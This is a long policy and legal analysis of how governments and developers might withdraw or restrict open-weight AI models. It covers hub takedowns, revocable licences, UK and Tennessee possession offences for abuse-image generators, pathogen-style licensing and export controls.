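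Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of illegal material must act quickly or lose its protection from liability. It must give the developer reasons for a removal, and larger platforms must also offer a way to complain. If officials pressure a platform to remove a program, the developer may have a claim against them. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may persuade a company to stop dealing with a speaker but may not coerce it. ICEBlock's developer sued federal officials on this ground.

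These rules deal mainly with access to material, and deleting a program from someone's phone is legally riskier. Google's store terms allow it to remove purchased content from a device because of critical security problems or breaches of the law. Those terms would help Google defend deleting an AI app it had supplied through the store, but would help much less with deleting a weights file the user got elsewhere.

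### Withdrawn models that stayed available

A model hub can delete a model's page or restrict it to people who apply for access. But git, the system that Hugging Face and GitHub use to share files, has "no effective 'kill switch'" for copies already downloaded (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024, *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*).

Microsoft released the language model WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face in April 2024 under the Apache licence. It deleted the model soon afterwards because it had not tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reposted the model, as the licence allowed, and Microsoft could not revoke the licence.

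In August 2024, the company Runway removed the Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been available for almost two years. Runway gave no public explanation. Programs set to download the model from that page stopped working for new users, but a copy elsewhere on Hugging Face soon replaced it. Deleting a page can therefore cause disruption, but only until people change the address in their software.

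In November 2025 Google removed the Gemma model from AI Studio, its website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a sexual-assault allegation against her. Google never attempted a full withdrawal. The weights remained available for download, so people could still run Gemma on their own computers.

Removed models can also reappear in large numbers. In May 2025 the hosting site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people. Users organised to save them, and by July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Oxford researchers had earlier counted almost 35,000 such models on public sites, most of them on Civitai. The counts used different methods, but they suggest that users had put a substantial minority back online within two months on Hugging Face alone.

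A hub could make it harder to repost a banned model. Hugging Face already computes a hash for each large file, so it could recognise an exact copy during upload, though not an altered one. But it isn't always clear when a hub has to act. American law has a notice-and-takedown procedure for copyright, but Gagnon and colleagues find no clear legal standard for models that are harmful in other ways.

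### What existing licences allow

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids certain harmful uses. The licensor reserves the right "to restrict (remotely or otherwise) usage of the Model in violation of this License", and users must make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". Stability AI left the latest-version requirement out of the licence for Stable Diffusion 2. Google included a similar requirement in its first terms for Gemma, in February 2024, and later removed it.

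The Gemma 3 terms allow Google to remotely restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement. Google can also terminate the agreement if a user breaks it, and the user must then "delete and cease use and distribution of all copies" of Gemma, including derivatives. Meta's Llama 3 licence similarly requires the user to "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials" if Meta terminates the agreement for a breach.

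A developer can't use these clauses to withdraw a model from everybody, because they apply only to users who have broken the terms. If Google discovered that Gemma 3 was dangerous, a lawyer who had used it only to summarise contracts would not have to delete it. The right to restrict use remotely is useful in practice only for a connected copy, where it would help the supplier defend itself against a claim of tampering with the user's computer.

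A licence is easier to enforce if copyright protects the model's weights. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement. But US copyright requires a human author, and a computer calculates the weights during training, so a court might decide that nobody owns a copyright in them. The licence would then be only a contract, and someone who got the file from a friend or a torrent could argue they never agreed to it.

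In March 2023, after someone leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice asking it to remove a tool for downloading them. The tool's author objected that copyright didn't cover weights, and no court settled the question.

### A licence that developers could revoke

Gagnon and colleagues, several of them lawyers in Canada, want developers to have the option of releasing a model under a "Modifiable" version of a familiar licence, such as M-MIT or M-Apache. The developer could later require everyone to do one of three things:

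1. move to a newer version of the model;
2. accept a new restriction on its use;
3. stop using it.

The developer would have to act in good faith, for example to fix a failed safeguard, prevent harm to society or avoid legal liability. It could not single out a competitor or start charging for a model that had been free. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the notice.

The paper describes a hypothetical model that analyses how people move, released to prevent accidents at work. The developer learns that others are using the model to identify people in mass surveillance, and bans that use for everyone. If there turn out to be too many ways to abuse the model, the developer can revoke the licence. Users get 30 days to comply in either case.

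With such a licence, Microsoft could have told everyone to stop using WizardLM-2. However, the draft wording only allows the developer to demand that people "cease using" the model. It doesn't mention deleting it, so a copy could lawfully stay on a disk. The clause also can't be added to past releases. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't mention revocation, but Gagnon and colleagues treat open-source permissions as permanent in practice. A court would probably sympathise with a business that had relied on that permission.

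One objection is that such a licence isn't open source in the usual sense. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, considers a program unfree if its developer can revoke the licence of someone who has done nothing wrong. Supporters of this view have practical as well as moral concerns. If a hospital spends a year testing a model for its own records, a change of licence could force it to start again.

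Gagnon and colleagues accept that some users would avoid such models, but reply that replacing a model is becoming easier because many companies already design their products to work with several language models. They also think developers might publish models they would otherwise keep private. Both predictions are reasonable, but the first applies better to a company that sends questions to a hosted model than to one that has retrained a model for a specialised job.

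The good-faith requirement would also leave room for dispute. A developer that revoked an old model just as it launched a paid one could say that the old model's safeguards had failed, and users would have trouble proving otherwise. An independent body could review the evidence before a revocation took effect, but that would delay the revocation in an emergency.

Another weakness is that notice may not reach every user. Someone may have downloaded the model from a copy of a copy, whose owner has since abandoned the project. The paper suggests that users could register for an email list, but notes that this could look like gatekeeping and would oblige developers to protect people's addresses. It also suggests that companies use the scanning tools that already check their software for licence problems. This could work well for a bank with a compliance department, but the lawyer with an offline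 laptop is unlikely to use such a tool.

### Finding an anonymous holder

A developer that wanted to enforce a deletion clause would first need to identify the people who had downloaded the model. Some models, such as Meta's Llama, are available only to people who log in and share their contact details, so Meta may be able to identify many of those who downloaded Llama directly. If anyone can download a model without logging in, the hub may have only the downloader's IP address.

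In the United States, the developer could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand records. The hub would supply the internet address, and the internet provider would identify the customer who was using it at the time. This can fail if the provider has erased its records or the person used a service that hides their address. Even a successful search identifies only the person who pays for the connection. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a federal appeals court held that this alone wasn't enough to accuse someone of copying a film, because other people could have used the same connection.

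The developer would then have to prove that the person was bound by the licence and still had the model, which an old download record doesn't show. A copy from a friend's USB stick leaves no record at the hub. The court could order an inspection of the computer, but would want some evidence first.

People who repost a model are easier to find because they do it in public. If copyright covers the weights, US law also lets the developer make the hosting site identify the uploader without first filing a lawsuit. American record companies likewise concentrated on people who shared songs, whose internet addresses were visible to others on the network. They sued about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008 before abandoning the campaign, and file-sharing remained widespread throughout.

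## Criminal bans on possessing software and AI models

A legislature can make it a crime to possess an AI model, which gives every holder in the country a reason to delete it, wherever the copy came from. A developer enforcing a licence has to find the holders and sue them one at a time. Tennessee criminalised possession in July 2025 for AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse images, and the UK Parliament passed a similar offence in 2026. Both laws cover tools built for a crime. Such a law would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model that turned out to be dangerous.

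### The British offence

Possessing child abuse images, including those made with AI, was already illegal in Britain. But offenders were taking ordinary image generators, training them further on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says these altered models were legal. It describes an anonymous web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that discovered the page, counted more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

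Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A generator is any "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or for "facilitating" their creation. This definition would cover a small add-on file that does nothing by itself but changes what an image model produces.

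A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". A bare weights file therefore counts even if it isn't software. Whether such a file is software is uncertain under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The images include photographs, computer-made pictures that look like photographs and, except in Scotland, certain drawings and cartoons.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. A company can commit the offence, and so can a director who agreed to it.

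In July 2026 the official text still marked section 72 as prospective, or not yet in force. Ministers bring such sections into force by regulations, and they had issued four sets for the Act by mid-October. Before charging anyone, a prosecutor would have to confirm that one of those sets covers section 72 and that the person still had the file after the section took effect.

### What "made or adapted" means

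The offence under section 72 depends on what someone made or altered the file for, not on what it can do. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a general image generator, so possessing an ordinary copy isn't an offence, even though some people have misused it. If someone trains it further on abuse images, the offence covers the altered version and every copy of it. A person who downloads a copy commits the offence even if they had no part in the training.

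Someone who keeps an unaltered copy and plans to make abuse images with it doesn't commit the possession offence. The older laws apply once that person makes an image.

The Act is harder to apply to models altered for another purpose. Suppose a hobbyist removes an image model's safeguards to make adult pornography, and the altered model can also produce abuse images. The Act doesn't specify whether "for use" refers to the hobbyist's intention or to what the alteration is obviously suited to. A prosecutor would probably look for evidence of purpose, such as the training pictures, the file's name or how the hobbyist advertised the model.

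According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models to produce abuse images. A court doesn't have to follow a factsheet, so a developer's protection depends on the phrase "made or adapted".

### Defences and authorised testing

Under section 72, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the holder knew what the file was. The holder has a defence if they prove that they didn't know and had no cause to suspect. English courts sometimes soften such rules, so that the defendant only has to produce some evidence of innocence, which the prosecution must then disprove. People who received the file without asking for it also have a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

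Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the online-safety regulator), and people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A hosting site isn't liable for a user's upload if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. Once someone reports a generator to the model hub hosting it, the hub therefore has to remove the file or risk prosecution.

The Act has no general defence for research. Section 72 has no "legitimate reason" defence, unlike the Act's separate offence of possessing pornography that depicts strangulation. A university laboratory that wanted to study how offenders alter models could try to rely on the defence for preventing crime, but that would be risky.

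Section 111 lets a minister create defences for people whom the government has authorised to test whether a model was made for producing illegal images, or can produce them. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. An AI company could use the same scheme to test its own general model, since a test that produced an illegal image might otherwise make the company guilty of creating it. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until the minister makes the regulations and they are authorised.

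### Tools for fake nude pictures

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer "generators of purported intimate images", the kind of app that San Francisco's city attorney asked Apple and Google to remove. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, and the Home Office issued police guidance in October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

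Section 99 doesn't cover possession, so a person who already has a nudifying program may keep it. Using it to make a picture of an adult without consent is a separate crime. In EU product law terms, section 99 works like a withdrawal and section 72 more like a recall.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that someone was making or supplying the tool for this use. An app labelled as a face-swapper could fall under section 99 if its advertising or results showed that it was meant for this use. The supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the pictured person's consent.

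That defence suits a hosted app, which can block requests and suspend users. The developer of an open-weight image model could remove nude pictures from the training data before release, but couldn't stop somebody from training the released model on such pictures later. If a court thought the offence covered a general model, it would have to decide whether the precautions before release were enough.

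### Tennessee's law

A Tennessee law that took effect on 1 July 2025 makes it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software or other technology specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Possession is a Class E felony, the state's least serious felony class, and distribution and production carry longer sentences.

The law requires the prosecution to prove knowledge, whereas a British defendant would have to disprove it. The words "specifically designed" may also be narrower than the British statute's "made or adapted". A defence lawyer could argue that the original developer designed the model for ordinary pictures and that a later user only trained it further. The prosecutor could answer that the altered model is a new technology with its own design. That answer seems right, since the law would otherwise not cover most of the tools it was written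 for. British prosecutors won't need this argument because their statute expressly covers adaptation.

### Gun blueprints and hacking tools

Legislatures banned people from keeping certain digital files long before they turned to AI. In 2015 the Australian state of New South Wales made it an offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to possess a digital blueprint for making a firearm on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine. Possession includes having a computer or storage device that contains the blueprint, and controlling a blueprint on a computer that somebody else holds, even abroad.

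The New South Wales law exempts people with a licence or permit to make the firearm. It also has defences for people who didn't know and couldn't reasonably have known that they had the file, for people who received it without asking for it and tried to get rid of it, and for conduct that benefits the public, such as law enforcement and some research. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the holder planned to print a gun.

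Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to outlaw programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers. Possession is criminal only if the holder intends to use the program for one of those offences. The article excludes authorised testing and the protection of computer systems, and countries may opt out of the possession rule.

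The negotiators had good reason for this caution, because a program that searches a network for weak passwords is as useful to the network's own security staff as to an intruder. When Germany made it an offence to make or obtain hacking programs, security professionals feared prosecution for doing their jobs. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaints in 2009 because it thought the offence didn't cover them. It held that the offence applies only to a program written or altered with the intention of committing computer crimes, and that this intention must be visible from the outside, for example in the program's design or marketing. A program that is merely suitable for crime doesn't qualify. A British court could usefully read "made or adapted" in the same way.

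All of these possession offences cover only files with a narrow criminal or dangerous purpose. They also protect people who don't know what they have or don't mean to misuse it, and they leave some room for testing or research. The British Act can punish simple possession of a model trained to produce abuse images because hardly anyone has an innocent use for one, whereas the treaty requires criminal intent because it covers tools such as password testers, which many people use legitimately.

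### A general-purpose model that turns out to be dangerous

Suppose researchers discover that a popular open-weight model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Its developer made it for office work and programming, and nobody has altered it. Replacing "abuse images" with "biological weapons" in the British or Tennessee offence wouldn't be enough to cover this model, because it wasn't made for that purpose.

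Parliament could ban people from keeping *any* model with the intention of using it to make such a weapon. This would be fair to the lawyer who uses the model to summarise contracts, but it would leave the lawyer's copy and almost all the others in place. The police would also have to prove what a holder was planning.

A law could instead ban every model that has the dangerous ability. People would then need to know what their models can do, which even developers find hard to establish. A model's abilities can change with a better prompt, further training or access to other software. Even the US government and Anthropic, with their specialists, disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. It would be unreasonable to imprison a hobbyist for getting the same question wrong.

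A published list of banned models would be clearer. Governments already ban drugs by naming them, and a minister could name a model and publish the hashes of its official files. Anyone could then check a copy in a few minutes. The ban would also have to cover derivatives, whose files would have different hashes, and a person who had downloaded a merged model from a stranger might not know that it was derived from a banned one. If the offence required knowledge of the model's origin, that person would not be guilty, but the copy would stay in use.

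Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without a criminal purpose, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. In 2009 the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which includes a bomb-making manual but not a train timetable. A general-purpose model is hard to classify under this test because the same file can produce both. Millions of people would also have a reasonable excuse for keeping one.

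A list combined with a knowledge requirement and a grace period is probably the most workable of these designs. But it would criminalise people merely for keeping a useful program, and legislators would need strong evidence of danger to justify that. They might prefer to let some holders keep the model under a licence.

### Whether banning weights restricts speech

In the United States, someone with a copy of a model could argue that it is a form of speech and that the First Amendment protects the right to have it. This argument began in court cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government treated publishing it as an export that required a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that his source code was protected expression because programmers use code to explain ideas to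 one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website.

The government can sometimes restrict code even though it is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had published a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting the program. It reasoned that the law behind the order targeted what the code did when run, not any idea it expressed. The government may regulate that function if it has a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

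Weights look more functional than Bernstein's program did, because no programmer wrote the individual numbers and nobody can learn an idea by reading them. But the developer chose the training data and how the model should answer, and millions of people use the model to read and write. A judge could reasonably see a ban on a language model as a restriction on its users' access to information, whether or not the weights themselves count as speech.

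Whether courts upheld a ban would depend largely on the government's reason for it. *Corley* would help the government defend a ban aimed at a model's ability to break into computers by itself. A ban aimed at what a model can tell people, for example about biological viruses, would look like a content-based restriction, which courts uphold only if it is narrowly written to serve a compelling interest. Preventing a biological attack is surely a compelling interest, but the government would have more trouble showing that it had to ban the whole model, including its harmless answers, particularly if the same information was available elsewhere.

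A ban on tools for making abuse images is much easier to defend on this ground, because the tools have so little other use.

### Private possession at home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of obscene film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for possessing them. Georgia could punish people for selling obscene films, but not merely for having them at home.

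The Court added in a footnote that states could still ban possession of things such as drugs, guns and stolen goods. It also refused to extend the protection to child abuse images in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Those images harm the real children in them for as long as they exist, and the Court thought punishing possession would shrink the market and encourage people to destroy their copies. The Court therefore accepted a possession ban as a way to remove existing copies, which is what a government would want from a ban on an AI model.

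Images of children who don't exist are a harder case. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images that weren't obscene and involved no real child. A later federal statute therefore focuses on obscene images. In 2024, federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg under this statute, alleging that he used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children and sent some to a 15-year-old boy.

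In February 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because *Stanley* protected private possession of obscene material at home and the government hadn't shown that the images involved real children. He allowed the production and distribution charges to go ahead. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

A person charged under Tennessee's law could build on Peterson's ruling by arguing that a state can't ban a tool for making pictures that people may lawfully keep at home. The state has a good response, because one copy of the tool can produce unlimited pictures, including pictures of real children, and many of these tools exist only because somebody trained them on photographs of real abuse. The reasoning in *Osborne* applies much better to such a tool than to a drawing. The state's case would be weaker if the developer had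 trained the model only on artificial images and it couldn't imitate a real child.

*Stanley* would offer less protection to someone who kept a listed general-purpose model. The government would compare a model that can attack hospitals to a gun, which the footnote supports, and the holder would compare it to a library. Each comparison fits some of what the model does, so an American court would want to know exactly which ability the ban was for.

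### Proving possession

The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guidance page on the Act's new pornography offences, explains that possessing an image generally means having custody or control of it. This can include having a file in a cloud account. Section 72 also does not define "possess", so a court would probably treat a model the same way.

Deletion usually ends possession, but traces can remain on the disk. In *R v Porter* (2006), a man had deleted abuse images and emptied his computer's recycle bin. The Court of Appeal in London held that a person who can no longer retrieve an image no longer has custody or control of it. Someone who deletes a model in the ordinary way and doesn't have the skill or software to recover it would have a good defence.

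To secure a conviction for possessing an image-generator, the police would normally need enough evidence for a search warrant, and would then have to find the file, which may have a meaningless name. An exact copy of a known generator will match its hash. For any other file, a specialist has to work out what the model is for, perhaps by running it, and the defence for investigating crime protects the specialist who does so. In a shared household, the prosecution also has to connect the file to a particular person. Chat logs, prompts and folders of training pictures can help show who had the model and that they knew what it was. A weights file with none of these on a family computer is much weaker evidence.

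If the disk is encrypted, British police can serve a notice requiring the suspect to hand over the key, and refusing is itself a crime. American police often can't compel this, because the Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

British border officers can find abuse images faster. They can require a traveller they reasonably suspect of carrying such images to unlock a phone or laptop. The factsheet describes a scan of about 15 seconds that compares the files with a police database of known images. The power covers only images, so officers can't scan for generators. Parliament could extend it, and police could add the hashes of known models to the database, but the scan would miss altered models, as it now misses new pictures, and any device that never crosses the border.

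### People who downloaded the file before the ban

A person possesses a file for as long as they keep it, so a new ban can apply to someone who got it when it was legal. For example, IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Justice told people on 16 October 2026 to permanently delete any images banned under the British pornography offences before those offences took effect on 6 November. Section 72 has no exception for people who already have an image-generator, so they would have to delete it before that section takes effect.

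American law also generally allows a possession ban to cover copies people acquired lawfully before it took effect. The Constitution forbids punishing people for something that was legal when they did it, but keeping a file after the ban is a new act. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's seizure of alcohol that a man had bought lawfully before the state banned possession. A court might view a ban more favorably if it gave people time to comply, and owners of a valuable model might ask for compensation.

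Three weeks may be enough for people who have deliberately collected something obviously objectionable. It would be far too short for a hospital that relied on a newly listed general-purpose model for its record-keeping, because the hospital would have to choose a replacement, test it and retrain its staff. But a longer period would give people more time to hide copies.

Some people with copies would never hear about the ban. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because she had no reason to know of the duty. The ruling has rarely helped later defendants, but it fits someone whose only crime was leaving an old file on a disk. A lawyer with a copy on an offline laptop, for example, could make the same argument.

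## Licensing powerful models like pathogens or nuclear material

A licensing law bans most people from having something but lets approved holders keep it under supervision. The United States controls anthrax bacteria and plutonium this way. A similar law could let a hospital keep a dangerous but useful AI model while requiring everyone else to delete it. But pathogens and nuclear material are hard to make and store, whereas anyone with a large enough disk can copy and keep a model's weights.

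### How the United States controls dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, bought plague bacteria by mail from a scientific supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying in his order. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of the most dangerous germs. After anthrax sent through the mail killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession.

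These "select-agent" rules cover about 60 viruses, bacteria and toxins, and the government must review the list at least every two years. To keep one of them, a laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. The registration lasts up to three years and covers particular agents, rooms and work. The FBI checks everyone who will have access and excludes, among others, people with serious criminal convictions.

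The laboratory must lock up its agents and keep an inventory. It needs approval before each transfer, and the recipient must confirm delivery within two business days. Inspectors can visit without warning. Anyone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

A hospital laboratory that finds a listed bacterium in a patient's sample doesn't need to register, but it must report the finding and normally has seven days to destroy the sample or pass it to a registered laboratory. The government also excludes some weakened strains, but the rules apply if a scientist makes one dangerous again.

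Fewer than 300 organisations hold registrations, and mistakes still happen. In 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. The following year the Army discovered that one of its laboratories had been shipping live anthrax it believed was dead.

### How regulators count nuclear material

American companies need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold plutonium or enriched uranium. They need stronger guards and barriers for larger amounts, and both sides of a transfer report it to a national database. A holder that no longer wants the material has to pass it to someone with a licence. Regulators can also detect a theft by measuring what is left:

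Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90. If inspectors find only 87, either someone has taken three kilograms or the measurements are wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors try to detect a loss of that size before anyone could turn the plutonium into a weapon.

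The calculation fails for weights, because a thief can take a copy and leave the original. If a hospital was licensed to hold one copy of a model and an employee posted it online, inspectors would still find one copy at the hospital, and the calculation would give zero.

### The same rules applied to weights

Vetting and secure storage would work best for an unreleased model. Its developer could keep the weights on a few guarded servers, vet the staff who can read them and record each time someone does. A small number of hospitals and laboratories could accept similar conditions in return for a copy.

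The other parts of the regime become much weaker once the developer has published the model. A laboratory has to keep a virus frozen and needs skilled staff to grow more of it, but many models can be stored on a USB stick. Regulators can use download records to find out who downloaded the official file, but not who copied it afterwards. Inspectors can visit a licensed hospital, but they don't know where to find people who never applied for a licence.

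Disposal is also harder to prove for a model than for a pathogen. A laboratory can destroy its last vial of a bacterium in front of a witness, but watching a hospital wipe a disk doesn't prove that the disk held the last copy of a model.

Some of the exemptions could work for models. People who discover they have a listed model could get seven days to report and delete it, like the hospital laboratory that finds an unexpected bacterium. This would be fairer than immediately prosecuting someone who had unknowingly downloaded it as part of a merged model. The law could also exempt versions whose developer has removed the dangerous ability, until someone trains it back in. An exemption for small amounts, which the pathogen rules allow for some toxins, would not work because anyone with one copy of a model can make more.

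A weights file resembles the published genome of a virus more than the virus itself. The select-agent rules cover smallpox but not its genetic sequence, which anyone can read online. Canadian scientists showed in 2017 that making a virus from its sequence is getting easier, when they built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from about $100,000 of mail-order DNA. They still needed a good laboratory and years of training, whereas running a weights file requires only a suitable computer and a free program.

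An American licensing law would also face a free speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any such system should include First Amendment protections, although it is unclear whether weights are speech.

### Deciding which models are on the list

The simplest list would contain the hash of each official file, but any change to a file also changes its hash. If someone altered one of the roughly 120 billion numbers in gpt-oss-120b, the model would behave almost exactly as before, but the file's new hash would not be on the list.

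An inspector could compare a model's weights with the original's. A model that someone has trained a little further usually keeps most of its weights close to the original's, so a program can measure the difference and flag a probable derivative. A programmer can make this harder by reordering the model's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers. The method also fails for distilled models, which learn from another model's answers and may share none of its weights.

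Congress has tried to solve the problem by defining covered models by their origin. A provision on military computers, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers any AI "or successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek. It also covers AI from High Flyer, a Chinese investment firm, and from any company that High Flyer supports or holds a stake of at least 20% in. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* notes that this is much wider than a ban on DeepSeek's own products.

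The wording covers the smaller R1 models that DeepSeek made from Llama and Qwen, because DeepSeek developed them. It may also cover a version of R1 that an American hobbyist has compressed. The Pentagon would probably say that it does, since compression adds little of the hobbyist's own work. But an American company that trained a new model on R1's answers could reasonably claim to be that model's developer.

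Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 is meant to close this gap. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the section would cover models "substantially derived" from restricted ones through further training, distillation, compression or merging. A company might still dispute whether this includes a merged model in which R1 supplied a tenth of the weights. Officials would also need evidence of a model's origins, which a developer could leave out of its documentation.

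A list based on capability would avoid questions of ancestry. It would cover any model that could, for example, break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. To apply such a rule, a regulator would have to specify:

1. the tasks in the test and the score that puts a model on the list;
2. the tools and number of attempts the model gets;
3. how much further training the testers may do first;
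4. who tests each new derivative and pays for it.

Whether a model requires a license could depend on how much testers may modify it before testing. In their November report on Chinese AI, two House committees said that removing a published model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A test of the model as downloaded could therefore miss what a holder could make it do a week later. But if testers could spend millions on training, almost any large model might require a license.

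The regulator would still need to publish names, because a hobbyist can't be expected to run the test. The most workable rule would probably list models by capability, then cover anything derived from them until somebody showed that a particular derivative was safe. People who wanted to keep a derivative would have to pay for testing, and many harmless ones would become illegal because nobody had paid to test them.

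### Controlling the export of weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the most advanced weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Commerce Department chose this threshold because it considered computing power a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, exports to any country would have needed a licence. The department would normally have approved exports to companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, and refused the rest.

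The proxy is easy to apply, but it can miss strong models that take less computing to train. A common way to estimate the computing used in training is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses at each step by the number of word fragments it trains on, and then by six. For V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, that gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

The rule did not apply to open-weight models of any size. ArentFox Schiff explains that American export regulations generally exclude published software and technology. Some closed models derived from open ones would still have needed a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* adds that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A Chinese developer could therefore have freed an American company from the licence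 requirement by publishing a stronger open model. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, criticises the exclusion because it left most open-source AI outside the controls.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic was the first to put a leading model itself under export controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*.

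The Commerce Department could narrow the exclusion of published material from export controls. It did so in 2020 for certain files that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun, so those files remain controlled even if someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would let the department punish an American company that published a listed model without a licence.

Export controls would do little about copies already abroad. An American lawyer with an offline copy could keep it, because export law covers sending things to other countries or to foreigners, not having them at home. The lawyer might need a licence to take a laptop holding the copy to a meeting in London.

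Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Controls work best on the developer, before publication. Just Security notes that anyone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. After publication, a government can still control the chips that large models need and the cloud companies that rent them out.

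Chip controls have had mixed results. An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, calls them "a cautionary tale, not a template" because Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of restrictions. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, but the developers' progress is still a good reason not to expect a chip shortage to keep a published model out of use for long.

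### The dispute over Chinese models

Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies have built products on them. Airbnb's customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, and the Composer 2 model in the programming tool Cursor is based on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report republished by ChinaTechNews.com.

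On 20 November 2026 two House committees published the results of an investigation begun in April. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, says they considered, among other questions, whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the two chairmen compare the Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone companies kept buying after Congress had warned against it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and put it into another product without saying where it came from.

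The chairmen's strongest evidence of danger concerns hacking. An American AI developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks on software about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen also cite press reports that someone used a DeepSeek model and a Chinese hacking tool to break into several large South Korean banks.

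*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main recommendations among the report's 12. The report recommends that Congress bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and that it support an American open-weight programme. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. None of the measures Smalley mentions would forbid private individuals from keeping a copy of a model.

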